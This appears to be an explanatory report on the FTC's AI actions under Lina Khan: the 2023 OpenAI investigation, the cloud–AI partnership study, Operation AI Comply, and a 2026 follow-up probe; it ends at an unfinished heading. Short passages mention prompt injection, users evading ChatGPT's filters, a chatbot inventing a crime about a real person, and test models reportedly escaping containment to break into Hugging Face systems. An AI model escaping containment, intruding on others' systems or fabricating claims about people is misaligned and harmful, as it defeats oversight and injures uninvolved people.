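# The Federal Trade Commission and AI under Lina Khan: the OpenAI investigation, the partnership inquiry and Operation AI Comply

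## The FTC's powers and its investigation of OpenAI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces federal consumer protection law and shares enforcement of competition law with the Justice Department. Lina Khan, a legal scholar known for a paper on Amazon and the limits of antitrust law, chaired it from June 2021 to January 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, midway through her term. Congress had passed no law specifically on generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request), so the FTC relied on general law for its three main actions: a 2023 investigation of OpenAI, a 2024 inquiry into large cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers, and five cases over deceptive AI products later that year.

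The main law was Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choices. The FTC need not prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A practice can be unfair without any false claim, but the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits of the practice do not outweigh it.

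The FTC can investigate a possible violation before any lawsuit by issuing a civil investigative demand (CID), a compulsory order for documents, written answers or testimony. An order under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, known as a 6(b) order, is also compulsory, but the FTC uses it for a study and alleges no wrongdoing when it sends one. According to the House transcript of a July 2023 hearing, however, Khan told a committee that nothing would stop the FTC from moving to enforcement if it came across unlawful practices during a study.

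A consent order is a settlement that ends a case by binding a company to stated conduct, without a trial or an admission of guilt. Much of its force comes from the threat of civil penalties, which the FTC can seek if a company breaks an order but generally cannot seek for a first breach of Section 5. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken that order.

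### The 2023 demand

On March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a Washington nonprofit called the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) filed a complaint with the FTC. The agency's guidance called for AI that is transparent, explainable, fair, based on sound evidence and accountable. CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) argued that GPT-4 met none of these requirements and asked the FTC to investigate the company and block further commercial releases of the model. A law firm's summary, O'Melveny's *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023), noted that CAIDP alleged violations of Section 5 but also of FTC guidance and of "emerging AI governance norms", and a company does not break the law merely by ignoring guidance or norms. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the FTC does not have to act on it.

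On July 13, 2023, The Washington Post published a partly redacted civil investigative demand (CID) that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. According to *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI*, a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the 20-page document contained 49 questions and requests for 17 classes of documents. The FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had "engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices" and whether it had acted unfairly or deceptively in ways that put consumers at risk of harm, including damage to their reputations. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the agency also intended to decide whether seeking monetary relief would be in the public interest.

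The leak of the document was unusual. Outsiders rarely learn of a consumer protection investigation before the FTC closes it or sues, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*. The FTC declined to comment. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the leak did "not help build trust", but promised to work with the agency and said he was confident that the company followed the law.

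A large share of the questions dealt with training data. The FTC asked whether OpenAI had scraped the text from websites or bought it from third parties, what kinds of content and which languages it contained, how the company vetted it, and what it did to remove personal information. OpenAI had already written in the GPT-4 system card, a document about the model's risks, that it removed personal information "where feasible". The law firm ArentFox Schiff inferred that some had remained. It guessed that the FTC's legal theory was that people who post on a social network disclose information for one purpose, and a developer that trains a commercial model on their posts uses it for another. If the FTC had established that theory, the consequences would have gone well beyond OpenAI, since developers commonly trained such models on scraped web pages.

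Another group of questions covered testing and risk assessment. OpenAI had to describe how it assessed a product's safety before launch, how it retrained and refined its models, and how it supervised the human reviewers in that work. CPO Magazine's *FTC Investigation Into OpenAI Opened Over Potential Consumer Protection Law Violations* notes that the FTC also asked about any decision to hold back or delay a model over safety concerns. The agency also requested the complaints OpenAI had received about the "safety challenges" listed in the GPT-4 system card, which included invented facts, hate speech, disinformation campaigns, weapons, hacking and lost jobs.

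The CID's questions about weapons and unemployment look out of place in a consumer protection case. ArentFox Schiff thought the answers would partly help the FTC learn about a technology that was new to it, and partly give it something to compare with OpenAI's public statements. The comparison better explains why the CID covered such risks, because the FTC has no mandate over weapons but does have one over a company that tells customers its product is safer than its own files show. The firm also suggested that the FTC might extend the "means and instrumentalities" theory to a model that made data breaches easy. Under that theory, a company breaks Section 5 by supplying others with the tools to deceive.

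The FTC's data security questions began with a bug in ChatGPT that, in March 2023, let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' billing details. OpenAI blamed a fault in the process that queues requests. The FTC asked how many people the bug had affected, what information it had exposed and what the company did about it. It also asked about other incidents, including prompt injection, in which someone writes an input that gets a model to ignore its earlier instructions. Other questions covered how OpenAI checked the outside developers who connected their own software to its models. The data security questions were the most conventional part of the CID. The FTC had brought scores of cases over poor data security, and a case about leaked billing details would not have needed a new theory about AI.

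The FTC asked OpenAI for every advertisement or public statement about the capabilities and accuracy of its products, and for its disclosures about their limits and risks. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*, the agency also asked for any research into how consumers understood the products and asked OpenAI to explain how it sold them to businesses.

### A false statement about a named person

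The questions with the least precedent concerned ChatGPT's statements about real people. OpenAI had to account for complaints that its models had made "false, misleading, disparaging, or harmful statements" about individuals, explain how it tested for such statements and responded to them, and say whether it treated public figures differently. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had sued OpenAI for defamation in June 2023. A user had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters, and the answer included an invented allegation that he had embezzled money from an organization.

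That falsehood alone would not have been enough for a deception case. Such cases usually depend on what a business tells its customers, so the FTC would have looked for a claim by OpenAI that ChatGPT gives reliable answers. It would then have had to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable users and that it mattered to their decision to use or pay for the product. The requests about marketing and consumer research were relevant to these questions. A survey in OpenAI's files showing that users took the answers for fact would have helped the FTC considerably, while prominent warnings about errors would have helped OpenAI. Walters would have had little role in such a case, because the person deceived is the user.

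An unfairness claim would have centered on the injury to him. He could not have avoided it, since he was not the one using ChatGPT. Showing that the injury was substantial would have been harder. One false paragraph that one person reads may do little damage, so the FTC would probably have needed a pattern across many people, which may be why it asked for complaints in bulk. It would also have had to argue that someone who never dealt with OpenAI counts as a consumer. Finally, the injury would have had to outweigh the benefits of a tool that millions of people find useful. That would likely have depended on whether OpenAI could have prevented many such errors, by better testing or filtering, without making the product much worse.

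Past cases gave the FTC limited help. In *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice*, published in The Regulatory Review, Patrick Lin called FTC cases about reputational harm rare. Mintz found one from 2002, when the agency acted against the drug company Eli Lilly for disclosing the email addresses of more than six hundred people who used Prozac. But those addresses were real and the people had given them to the company, so the case differs from one in which a chatbot makes up a crime. Walters lost his own suit in May 2025. The Georgia court gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong and to the lack of actual damage to him, and both points would have been problems for the FTC too.

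### Objections over authority and speech

On the day of the leak, Khan was testifying before the House Judiciary Committee. Dan Bishop, a Republican from North Carolina, had seen the news on Twitter and asked her what authority the FTC had for the investigation. Khan would not discuss nonpublic matters, but she described a general concern that people's sensitive information was turning up in answers to strangers, along with "libel, defamatory statements, flatly untrue things". Bishop objected that defamation is a matter of state law. Khan replied that the FTC does not deal with defamation directly but looks for substantial injury to people, which "can look like all sorts of things".

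Her reply is legally sound, since state law and Section 5 often cover the same conduct. A seller of fake cures, for example, can be liable for fraud under both. But her reply did not address Bishop's larger complaint that Section 5 is thinly worded and lets a majority of commissioners decide what is unfair. Khan responded to that complaint by saying that Congress had considered listing the forbidden practices in the statute but decided against it because businesses would find a way around any list. Later in the hearing, she told another Republican, Cliff Bentz, that courts had accepted harm to health and safety, not only financial loss, as substantial injury, but she did not mention harm to reputation.

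Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the FTC, took the objections further in a letter of September 11, 2023 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). He noted that ChatGPT had helped draft it. Cruz argued that Congress had never authorized the agency to police AI, and that computer code cannot violate Section 5 independently of how a consumer uses it. He wrote that the FTC had traditionally acted on the harm from a product's use, not on its design, and he compared inspecting training data to regulating the design of cell phones to enforce the do-not-call registry.

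The claim about past practice is too strong, because the agency's data security cases had long dealt with how companies set up and ran their systems. Cruz also wanted documents showing that, before it sent the CID, the FTC had reason to believe OpenAI had violated Section 5. The FTC would have little use for its investigative power if it had to prove its case first, and Cruz's own letter cites a lower standard, which is reason to believe that the recipient holds evidence of an unfair or deceptive practice.

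His argument about speech was stronger. The FTC had asked for complaints about "harms of representation" and "disinformation", and about users who wrote prompts to get around ChatGPT's filters. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so the questions about marketing raised no speech problem, but an order requiring a developer to remove bias or disinformation from a model's answers would raise a serious one. At the July hearing, when a congressman asked about the government's role in deciding what counts as misinformation, Khan had said that the FTC was "not involved with that" and dealt with deceptive advertising. That is hard to reconcile with the breadth of the CID. The FTC could argue that it was asking what complaints OpenAI had received and what it did about them, without ordering it to change anything. Cruz thought the questions alone could chill speech, especially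 those about users.

### What became of it

The FTC is not known to have filed a complaint against OpenAI, reached a settlement with it or announced the end of the 2023 investigation. This is weak evidence of whether the investigation is still open, because many investigations end without action and the agency only sometimes publishes a letter when it closes one. In October 2024 another advocacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), again urged the FTC to act. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) dealt with OpenAI's products and its use of personal data scraped from the web. Khan left three months later, and in 2025 the White House instructed the agency to review the investigations begun under her.

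The FTC never tested in court its most novel idea, that Section 5 covers damage a chatbot does to a person's reputation. Lin had suggested in 2023 that the CID was useful by itself as a checklist of the practices the agency expected from AI companies, and other developers' lawyers read it that way. But a list of questions is not binding, and without a complaint or an order, a company could not tell which of the 49 answers might have got it into trouble.

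### The 2026 investigation

The FTC investigated OpenAI again under Andrew Ferguson, a Republican whom President Trump made chair in January 2025. On September 30, 2026, the agency confirmed that it had opened an investigation that summer into the risks that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies posed to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency was also looking at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for safety. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models being tested had escaped their closed environment and broken into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Walker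 also reported that Ferguson was suspicious of the industry's own warnings and had said AI firms were trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors.

On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had issued the subpoenas to look for consumer protection violations (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026,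 *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The 2026 investigation uses the same legal power as Khan's FTC did in 2023, and both times the agency asked about security, safeguards, privacy and what the companies told the public. The newer investigation has a wider range of targets, and its demands are more than twice as long. The central harm has also changed. In 2023 the FTC asked mainly what a chatbot might reveal or invent about a person. The background to the 2026 investigation was AI agents, which act on computers by themselves, breaking into other organizations' machines. The 2023 questions leaked, but the 2026 ones are public only in outline, so a closer comparison is not possible. Cruz's objection that the FTC should look at how a product is used, not how it is designed, would apply at least as well to a Republican chair's questions about how companies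 contain models they have not yet released.

On October 4, before the CIDs went out, Khan said in ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26* (2026) that people should take reports of investigations by this administration with "a huge grain of salt". She argued that Ferguson had said openly that the president decides what the FTC does, and that the administration had been undoing settlements with companies that broke the law. Her best guess was that the reports served to maintain political leverage. She said it "strains credulity" that AI executives who were guests at the White House would then get a credible subpoena from the same administration.

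Ten days later both companies had subpoenas, so the strongest reading of her remark no longer held. The suspicion about leverage is harder to dismiss. The demand for testimony reached Anthropic on the day it was pitching its stock offering to investors, and the company had already warned them that it expected to remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny. On the other hand, Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models, though companies going public list many risks that never happen. Khan was also judging her own successor. A filed complaint would be better evidence than any of this, but none was known as of early December 2026.

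She had no such doubts about the law, and said that existing statutes already covered AI agents that hack. As an example, she cited the cases the FTC had brought during her tenure against companies with inadequate cybersecurity. The analogy is closest when a developer has promised its customers safeguards that it did not have. If an agent breaks into the servers of a business that never dealt with the developer, the FTC would again have to explain, as with Walters, which consumers were injured.

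## The inquiry into the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships

Six months after its demand to OpenAI leaked, the FTC opened an inquiry into the companies that financed AI developers. Training and running a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which developers mostly rent from cloud providers. By late 2023 each of the three largest cloud providers had invested in a leading developer: Microsoft in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The cloud providers also built their own models, so Microsoft, for example, was OpenAI's investor, supplier and competitor.

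### Why the FTC chose a study

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act normally requires companies to notify the FTC before they close a large merger. The companies filed no notice for any of the three partnerships, and *Cloud service-AI partnerships* (Weber and Levesque, 2025) explains why. Microsoft's investment did not give it control of OpenAI, which was exempt anyway as a nonprofit. Amazon and Google bought convertible notes from Anthropic, a form of debt that later turns into shares, and buyers of such notes need not notify anyone until the notes convert. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, criticized the cloud providers for structuring the deals in ways that avoided notification.

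The FTC can challenge a deal that the companies did not have to report. But it would have to convince a court that the deal may substantially lessen competition in a particular market, and in early 2024 it knew the terms only from press reports and company announcements. With 6(b) orders, it could demand the contracts without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Khan said the agency wanted to know whether the ties let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access" (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC launches inquiry into artificial intelligence deals such as Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*).

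The FTC announced the orders on January 25, 2024, after a 3–0 vote. They went to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had 45 days to respond. The agency asked for the contracts and the reasons behind them. It also asked how much say each company had in its partner's product launches, prices and hiring, and what senior managers had written about the deal's effect on competition. Other requests covered exclusivity, each company's willingness to supply firms outside the partnership, and any information the companies had given to other governments.

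FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) on January 17, three days before the change of administration. They had only documents from the five companies up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025, with no evidence from rival cloud providers or smaller developers. They blacked out names and figures to protect trade secrets, so readers often learn only that "at least one" partnership contained a certain term. Staff did not define a market, and they did not find that anyone had broken the law or that competition had suffered.

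### The terms of the deals

Staff took the size of the investments from public sources. Together they came to about $24 billion.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to the second $4 billion invested |
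| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The cloud commitments were one of five groups of terms. The others were equity and revenue sharing, consultation and exclusivity rights, shared resources and information, and product integration.

Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. Public reports had described revenue sharing in all three partnerships, and internal documents confirmed it for more than one. In those documents, some of the companies recognized that a cloud provider might buy its partner outright, though others were less keen on such a purchase.

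The cloud providers' influence varied from deal to deal. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The most restrictive term that staff described was a parity requirement in at least one deal. The developer could not release a new model on its own service before the partner's cloud had it, or keep substantially better models for its own service. A cloud provider understandably does not want to be left with older or weaker models than the developer it helped fund, but the requirement takes away one of the developer's ways of winning customers directly.

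The partners exchanged resources and information. Developers got discounts on computing power, in some cases much larger than certain advertised discounts, though FTC staff could not tell whether other big customers had negotiated the same. A large discount was not by itself a sign of favoritism, since Google publicly offered about 56 percent off some AI servers for a three-year commitment. Cloud providers got access to models and training methods, sometimes with the right to sell products based on them. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other's teams. The partners also designed chips together, and some shared or planned to share training data. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work.

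Product integration was the part of the partnerships visible to customers. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its office software and search engine, and Amazon sold access to Claude through its Bedrock service. Through these products, the developers reached businesses that already had accounts with the cloud providers.

### Circular spending

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for deals that require a developer to spend much of a cloud provider's investment on that provider's services. Amazon's first investment in Anthropic is the simplest example. Amazon invested $4 billion, and Anthropic reportedly committed to spend the same amount on Amazon's cloud over five years.

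If Anthropic keeps to the contract, Amazon gets the whole $4 billion back as cloud revenue. It also keeps its stake and gains a large customer, feedback on its chips and a popular model to sell to others. In return, Amazon has to supply $4 billion worth of computing. Staff gave no figure for what that costs, but suppose each dollar of cloud service costs Amazon 60 cents in chips, buildings and electricity. Amazon then spends $4 billion on the stake and $2.4 billion on the service, and takes in $4 billion. Ignoring interest, it has paid $2.4 billion for a stake priced at $4 billion.

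That calculation assumes that Amazon would not have sold this capacity without the investment. If Amazon could have sold it to other customers at the same price, or if Anthropic would have rented it anyway, the stake costs Amazon the full $4 billion. AI chips were scarce in 2023, so the real cost was probably closer to $4 billion at first, and any discount for Anthropic would have raised it.

The arrangement also lowers the investor's risk. One cloud provider noted in an internal document that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. The documents suggested that several companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although at least one company had said publicly that separate teams decided on each. One cloud provider listed a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the partnership. In Google's case, the reported cloud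 commitment was larger than the investment.

Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers or invest in them, which is not illegal in itself. Whether it harms competition depends on how it affects others who need the product and customers who later want to switch suppliers.

### Access to computing power and talent

A cloud provider that owns part of a developer gains when that developer does well, so it has a reason to keep scarce chips from the developer's rivals. Exclusive deals could also hurt smaller cloud providers by denying them the chance to serve the largest customers. The internal documents show that chips were in short supply. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed chips in bursts. According to an internal complaint, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips,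 which encouraged hoarding.

Neither document shows that a cloud provider held back chips to protect its partner. The startups could not commit to long contracts, which is an ordinary commercial reason to serve them last. The published text does not name the large customers. Amazon told investors in October 2024 that chip supply was the main bottleneck. To prove harm, the FTC would need to show that a cloud provider turned developers away because of its stake in a competitor, that those developers could not get enough computing power elsewhere, and that competition among AI models suffered as a result.

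The evidence on talent was thinner. Staff asked whether the partnerships might concentrate scarce researchers in a few firms. They noted that in 2024 Inflection's chief executive had moved to Microsoft, Adept's to Amazon and a former chief executive of Character.AI to Google, but those moves came out of deals outside the three partnerships. For the partnerships themselves, the FTC would have to show that exchanges of staff or hiring terms left other developers unable to recruit.

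### Switching costs

Switching costs are the contractual and technical expense of moving from one cloud provider to another. A developer that has promised to spend billions with one provider has less to spend elsewhere, and an exclusivity clause can rule out a second provider. FTC staff doubted that the developers had much choice about such terms, because cloud providers were by far their largest source of money and computing power.

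The report cites OpenAI's move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, after their 2019 agreement as an example of a slow technical transfer. Staff inferred that the move was still under way 17 months later from a note reading "move to azure" in OpenAI's public code. The note accompanied a change to the code for GPT-2, an older model, so it is at best a rough measure of how long the move took. The argument about chips is stronger. Amazon and Google rent out chips of their own design that no other cloud offered at the time, and a developer that has written software for Amazon's chips must rewrite part of it before moving to another cloud.

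High switching costs can hurt a developer without hurting competition. The FTC would have to show that the commitments tied up so much demand, for so long, that rival cloud providers could not grow, or that developers paid more or built worse models because they could not easily switch. It would also have to account for the discounts and guaranteed capacity that developers received in exchange.

### Access to sensitive information

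The internal documents show that one cloud provider received weekly data on its partner's revenue. One provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" that showed what computing resources AI would need. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and at least one saw the partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive. A company described the risk that a cloud provider would clone its partner's research. Weber and Levesque point out that the shared data could include a developer's sales on a rival provider's cloud, giving the investor information about that rival.

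The developers had agreed to share much of this in return for money and computing power. A cloud provider that learns to build good models may even add to competition. The FTC would therefore need evidence of harm, such as developers investing less because they expected copying, or companies competing less hard because they knew each other's plans. Staff documented the access and, in at least one case, a plan to use it, but no resulting harm. In a blog post, the FTC left open how cloud providers passed information between their own AI, investment and cloud teams. This matters because a cloud provider poses much less of a threat if its cloud team keeps customers' data from its model builders.

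### The Republican commissioners' partial dissent

The commissioners voted 5–0 to let staff issue the report, but the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the chapter on these three concerns (Section 5 of the report, not of the FTC Act). Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a study of three deals, completed within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the AI industry or even about the partnerships. He told readers to skip the chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism". But he shared the underlying worry, writing that AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the big technology companies and that the FTC had to make sure they did not control AI innovators to blunt that challenge.

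The staff's caveats support Ferguson on the limits of the evidence, since the staff wrote that the partnerships' effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. But the staff also avoided the broad conclusions he warned about, and wrote almost throughout of what "could" or "might" happen. The chapter contains evidence not in the rest of the report, including the documents about startups and hoarding, so a reader who skipped it would miss some of the material Ferguson praised the study for uncovering.

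His criticism applies better to Khan's summary. In the FTC press release, she said the report shed light on how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive startups of what they need. Staff had described how this might happen but had not found that it had happened. *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, an article from the Lexington Institute, a think tank, dismissed the whole report as a "nothing-burger". That is too harsh, since the parity requirement and the weekly revenue data came from documents the public had never seen.

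Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, valued the more detailed picture of the deals. She suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between cloud providers and developers contained conditions that restrict free speech in consumer products. She pointed to AI commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration and to what she called lopsided censorship by some cloud companies. She did not cite any such contract term, so her concern was at least as speculative as those in the chapter she rejected.

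### What happened to the partnerships

Microsoft gave up its exclusive position with OpenAI in stages. According to Weber and Levesque, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior to pressure it. That October the companies restructured the deal. Microsoft (2025) announced that it held about 27 percent of OpenAI's new for-profit company, worth roughly $135 billion, and that it no longer had the right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Azure would remain the only cloud through which outside software developers could connect to OpenAI's models until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that matches people at most work.

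That restriction ended early, in April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google. In exchange for ending the restriction, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products it resold, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI's own payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a cap.

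Anthropic added investors and suppliers. In November 2025 Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure services, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. Fortune (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion the same month, $10 billion of it immediately, and that Google's stake was about 14 percent, with a contractual limit of 15 percent. Anthropic now offers Claude on all three large clouds and has signed a deal with SpaceX for computing capacity, but it still calls Amazon its primary cloud provider.

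These deals weaken the concern about exclusivity, since both developers moved to several clouds without an FTC order. But they were two of the most sought-after customers in the world, and a smaller developer might not have been able to renegotiate. The financial commitments have also grown. Those reported in early 2025 came to at least $7 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has now committed at least $276.2 billion to the three cloud providers, with $121.3 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay for the capacity as the companies deliver it, even if it doesn't use all of it.

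With three suppliers, Anthropic has a fallback if one fails to deliver, but it cannot easily leave any of them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's own customers, who can leave at any time. The company plans to set up its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). This could reduce its dependence on the cloud providers.

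Circular spending describes Anthropic less well than it used to. In the first half of 2025, the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so much of that money had to come from investors, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). A year later, these costs took 55 percent of its $16.3 billion in revenue, so customers' payments could cover them. But investment and supply remain closely tied. Amazon has a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). Amazon's $8 billion of notes are converting into nonvoting stock. Since the notification law covers voting shares, the conversion may not require a notice to the FTC either.

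The concern about sensitive information is at least as strong as before. Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and since October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI on its own. All three cloud providers now do business with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each may see usage data from two companies that compete with each other and with it. The published terms do not show whether these deals left any smaller developers without chips.

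### The UK decisions and the wider Microsoft investigation

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships under merger law and stopped none of them. It closed the Amazon–Anthropic case in September 2024 because Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small to give it jurisdiction. In November 2024 it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained actual control, so there was no new merger to review.

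All three decisions were about jurisdiction, and the CMA never ruled on whether the partnerships harmed competition. It did consider the effect on competition of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, and found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. By June 2026 the CMA was investigating whether Microsoft had "strategic market status", which would let it set rules for the company's conduct even without a merger. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) lists AI among the issues that respondents raised.

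The press reported in late 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, covering its cloud business, software licensing and AI. The agency continued the investigation under Ferguson in 2025. In such an investigation, the FTC can demand evidence from rivals and customers. Staff did not have that evidence for the partnership study.

Weber and Levesque expected the FTC under Ferguson to leave the partnerships alone unless cloud providers used their dominance to stifle innovation or cut developers off from computing power. They cited his statement in a May 2025 merger case that new companies cannot take on dominant ones "without tremendous resources". That reasoning supports letting large companies invest in AI developers, but less strongly when the investor is itself dominant. As of early December 2026, the FTC was not known to have challenged any of the three partnerships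 or to have filed a complaint in the wider Microsoft investigation.

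## Operation AI Comply: five cases about deceptive AI products

While its staff studied the cloud partnerships, the FTC brought cases against much smaller companies that sold AI products to the public. The FTC (2024) announced five of them on September 25 as Operation AI Comply, though it had filed one in June. Khan said the cases made clear that there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Three were against sellers of online stores that AI would supposedly make profitable, one was against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", and one was against Rytr, whose software could write consumer reviews. The commissioners voted 5–0 for every case except Rytr's, which they approved 3–2.

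### Online stores that promised income from AI

Ascend Ecom, FBA Machine and Ecommerce Empire Builders sold ready-made online stores and used AI as a selling point. FBA Machine, for instance, said its "AI-powered" tools would help set prices and maximize profits.

| Seller | What customers paid | Income promised | Judgment in the 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend Ecom | Tens of thousands of dollars, plus tens of thousands for inventory | Five figures a month by the second year | $25 million |
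| FBA Machine | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | A "7-figure business" | $15.7 million |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Almost $2,000 for training, or up to $35,000 for a store | $10,000 a month | $9.8 million |

The FTC alleged that the promised income rarely or never arrived. It put customers' losses at at least $25 million for Ascend and more than $15.9 million for FBA Machine. It said Ecommerce Empire Builders had no evidence that its clients could make $10,000 a month. Ascend also allegedly pressed unhappy customers to change or delete bad reviews, and threatened to withhold a "guaranteed buyback" from those who posted them. FBA Machine's owner had run the business as Passive Scaling but changed the name after customers demanded refunds and sued.

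AI mattered more to the advertising than to the legal case, because the FTC could prove its main charge by comparing the promised income with what customers earned, whatever the software did. According to the court's order in *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend*, the agency also relied in that case on the Business Opportunity Rule, which covers sellers of such ventures. The rule was useful because a 2021 Supreme Court decision had made it much harder for the FTC to win refunds under Section 5 alone.

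All three sellers settled in 2025, under the new administration, and the commissioners approved each settlement 3–0. The sellers accepted permanent bans on selling business opportunities and agreed to turn over assets for refunds. The order against Ecommerce Empire Builders, entered in May, took rental properties and luxury watches from the company and its owner. The court entered the order against Ascend in August. FBA Machine's settlement dates from July 30, according to Mondaq's *FTC Updates* (2025). The FTC agreed to suspend part of each judgment because the defendants could not pay, so many customers are unlikely to get all their money back. The defendants will owe the full amount if they lied about their finances.

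### DoNotPay's untested lawyer

DoNotPay told subscribers that they could "sue for assault without a lawyer" and that its service would quickly write legally valid documents. Its website carried praise credited to the Los Angeles Times. According to Gizmodo's *DoNotPay Has to Pay Up Over ‘World’s First Robot Lawyer’*, the FTC traced the quotation to a section of the newspaper's site where high school students post their writing.

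The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The company also offered to search a small business's website for hundreds of kinds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, a service the FTC said did not work.

Under long-standing FTC doctrine, an advertiser that makes a factual claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for it. The FTC therefore had to prove only that DoNotPay lacked evidence that its documents were as good as a lawyer's, not that the documents were bad. The doctrine suits AI products well because it makes the seller responsible for measuring their quality, which can vary from one answer to the next.

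The commissioners finalized the settlement on January 16, 2025, again by a 5–0 vote. The FTC required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that opposed the Rytr case, wrote in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) that the other four cases, including this one, involved traditional deception and fell well within the FTC's authority.

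### What Rytr's tool wrote

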